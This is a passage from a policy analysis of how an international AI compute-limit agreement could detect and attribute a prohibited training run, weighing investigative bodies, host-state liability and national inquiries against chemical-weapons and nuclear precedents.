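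Governments would then disagree about who was responsible. American officials might identify the Chinese developer from the customer checks that US export rules require, but other governments could not examine those records, so they would have to decide how far to trust the United States.

The test-ban organisation shares its raw data with every member. An AI body could not easily do the same, because records from AI chips, unlike measurements of ground vibrations, may contain trade secrets. If members received only summaries, they could not check an accusation for themselves.

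MIRI's draft takes a middle course that would be hard for companies and smaller states to accept. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, but the draft gives no other party this right. American officials could therefore learn a Chinese developer's methods, while Malaysia might not see all the evidence about a data centre on its territory. Inspectors may report only what is relevant to the agreement, so the protection of secrets would depend heavily on what they chose to record.

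### One investigating body or two

If one body handled both tasks, its detection team would confirm the run and have it stopped, and its attribution team would trace the customer. The Kafr Zeita case shows the danger of making the attribution team wait years for the detection team to finish. Computer records may disappear within months. Amazon's cloud service, for example, by default keeps account activity history for 90 days. The detection team should therefore copy and seal account, payment and login records on the day of the halt, even if it has no authority to name those responsible.

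The argument that investigators get better access if they cannot assign blame is weaker here than in Syria. Assad's government controlled the territory and was also the main suspect. Malaysia would control the data centre but would not be the developer, so it would have good reason to help investigators identify the developer. Resistance would more likely come from China, where investigators would want to interview staff and examine company records. A bar on naming would help most at that stage, when investigators would also need the authority to name someone.

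Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a separate violation. China would then face consequences for shutting investigators out, even if nobody could prove who had ordered the run. This is safer than treating the refusal as proof of guilt, because a government might refuse access to protect military or commercial secrets. Baker and colleagues also note that states could presume that a refusal conceals a substantive violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. In the Malaysian case, that presumption would carry a greater risk of blaming the wrong state.

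Two separate bodies would provide a stronger check on mistakes, because the attribution body could reject the detection body's findings without embarrassing its own colleagues. Employees at the data centre might also speak more freely to a detection body that could not use their statements to assign blame, as air accident investigators hope witnesses will. But the second body would then have to gather some of the evidence again, and attribution could come years after the first finding, as it did for flight MH17. The second body would also need a mandate that no single state could end, which the JIM lacked.

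Under any of these arrangements, states would still need a fair way to decide on a penalty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, neither the accuser nor the accused may take part when the Executive Council decides whether to stop a challenge inspection. A similar rule for penalties could not work in MIRI's two-member Council if the United States accused China, because nobody would be left to vote. A council the size of the IAEA's 35-member board could exclude both and still decide. The United States and China might refuse to join an agreement that gave other countries so much power over them, which may be why MIRI gave each a veto. The vetoes would make it easier for them to join but would also make penalties against them less likely.

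### Holding the host state responsible

If Malaysia had to answer for every run on its territory, inspectors would only need to confirm that a run occurred and where. They would not have to examine the developer's code or trace its payments, so this design would protect trade secrets best. It would also put the duty on a government that can order the operator to cut the power. MIRI's draft comes close to this rule with its prohibition on permitting runs.

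The main objection is that Malaysia could suffer for something a foreign customer concealed from it. A hostile government could rent chips in a rival's territory to get the rival into trouble. Strict responsibility might also encourage a host to hide a run it discovered, because reporting the run would incriminate the host.

A defence for careful hosts would reduce these problems. Malaysia could avoid a penalty by showing that it had required identity checks on large customers, reported the run promptly, halted it and preserved the records. Investigators would then ask whether Malaysia had done enough to prevent the run. This test is more demanding than the one in the Corfu Channel case, where Albania was at fault because it knew about the mines. The rule would give governments a reason to supervise their data centres before anything went wrong.

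Holding the host responsible works poorly when developers split a run between countries. If ten states each hosted 10,000 of the chips, each would see only 10²⁵ operations, one tenth of the total. None would notice a breach of a 10²⁶ limit from its own share, so an international body would have to combine their records.

The rule also does not punish the developer, which could move to another host. MIRI's draft suggests a partial answer in its notes on restricted research. These describe a company in one country whose employee in a second remotely operates chips in a third. Each state must prevent the part that takes place within its jurisdiction. In the example, this would make Malaysia responsible for the data centre, Singapore for the subsidiary and China for the developer. However, investigators would still have to identify the developer before they could hold China responsible.

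### A national investigation with international help

Malaysia could also lead the investigation and ask an international body to check its methods, as Ukraine did with the OPCW. Malaysian police could use national law to seize computers and question the operator's employees, which foreign inspectors usually have no power to do. International experts could confirm that the police had copied the records correctly and that the chips had been training a model. Confidential material could stay in Malaysia, so fewer foreign officials would see it.

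Malaysia might finish sooner than Ukraine did, because its investigators would have immediate control of the site and would not be working in a war zone. But the international experts would check how Malaysia handled the evidence, so they might not detect a biased conclusion. Malaysia would have an interest in blaming the customer and protecting its data centre industry. It might also hesitate to accuse a company from China, its largest trading partner.

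Malaysia could fine the operator or prosecute local managers, and it could ask Singapore to investigate the subsidiary. It could not force China to hand over the developer's executives. Penalizing the developer would require either Chinese cooperation or other countries willing to restrict the company's access to chips and markets.

A national investigation would be least convincing if the host country were investigating its own developer. An American inquiry into a leading American lab, or a Chinese inquiry into a Chinese one, would require a government to expose a company it might depend on for economic or military advantage. Other parties would therefore need the right to send an international team in such cases, without the host's invitation or a vote that the host could veto.
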